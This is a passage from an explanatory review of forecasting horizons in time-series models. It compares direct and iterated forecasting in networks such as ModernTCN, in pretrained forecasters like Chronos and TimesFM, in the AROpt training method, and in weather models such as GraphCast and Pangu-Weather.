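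These changes in the rankings may not be due to the horizon, because the networks received 24 hours of prices for the shorter forecast and 96 for the longer one. The rankings are also weak evidence of useful skill. If prices followed a random walk, repeating the latest price would give an RMSE 124% higher over 24 hours than over 4. ModernTCN's RMSE rose by nearly as much, 121 to 122%, on the same three assets. On average, the networks predicted the direction of price changes correctly only 50.08% of the time.

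### Pretrained forecasters

The developers of a pretrained forecaster do not know what horizon a user will want. Wolff and colleagues note that current models either forecast a fixed number of steps, which the user can cut short, or feed their own forecasts back in as inputs to reach later steps. Many combine the two by forecasting a block of steps at once, then using that block as input for the next.

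Amazon's first Chronos models drew one value at a time from a predicted distribution and fed it back as input. Their successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, predict many steps per pass. Google's original TimesFM predicted 128 steps at a time, so it needed six passes for a 720-step forecast. Ma and colleagues identify TimesFM as the method most similar to their own, although TimesFM relies on training with a huge collection of series, while their method trains an ordinary network on a single data set.

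A pretrained model can lose accuracy at longer horizons even when it doesn't feed its own forecasts back in as inputs. In Brini's volatility study, the accuracy of TimesFM 2.5 relative to the benchmark fell between 1 and 22 days ahead. The model can forecast 22 steps in one block, so errors accumulated through feedback cannot explain the decline. Comparisons between pretrained models are poor evidence about output strategy because the models also differ in size, training data and input length.

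### Training through the iteration

Developers can also train a network for iteration by running it forward several times, adding up the errors from all the passes and adjusting the weights to reduce the total. This takes more computing time and memory, because the calculation has to keep the intermediate results of every pass. Green and colleagues trained their small two-step networks on ETTm1 this way. Ma and colleagues did not, because they wanted to isolate the effect of block length. Shen and colleagues, whose iterated transformers did so badly, did not use this method either.

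*AROpt* (2026) proposes a training method for iterated forecasts, in which one network can reach any horizon by feeding its forecasts back in as inputs and joining the outputs of successive passes. It reports lower errors than its baselines in most tests. However, some large gains occur at 96 steps, where the network runs only once, so better handling of fed-back forecasts cannot explain them. At that horizon, for example, the MSE of one transformer on Traffic fell from 0.464 to 0.385.

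Weather models rely on iteration more than any of these networks. GraphCast moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. Its developers trained it first on single steps and then through as many as 12 in a row, or three days. Training through more steps improved its forecasts at long lead times but made them less accurate at short ones. It also encourages smooth forecasts, which may be one reason Google's river forecasts became less variable when they used GraphCast's output. Huawei's Pangu-Weather reduces the number of passes by combining separate models for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It reaches 56 hours in five passes (24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1), where the hourly model alone would need 56.
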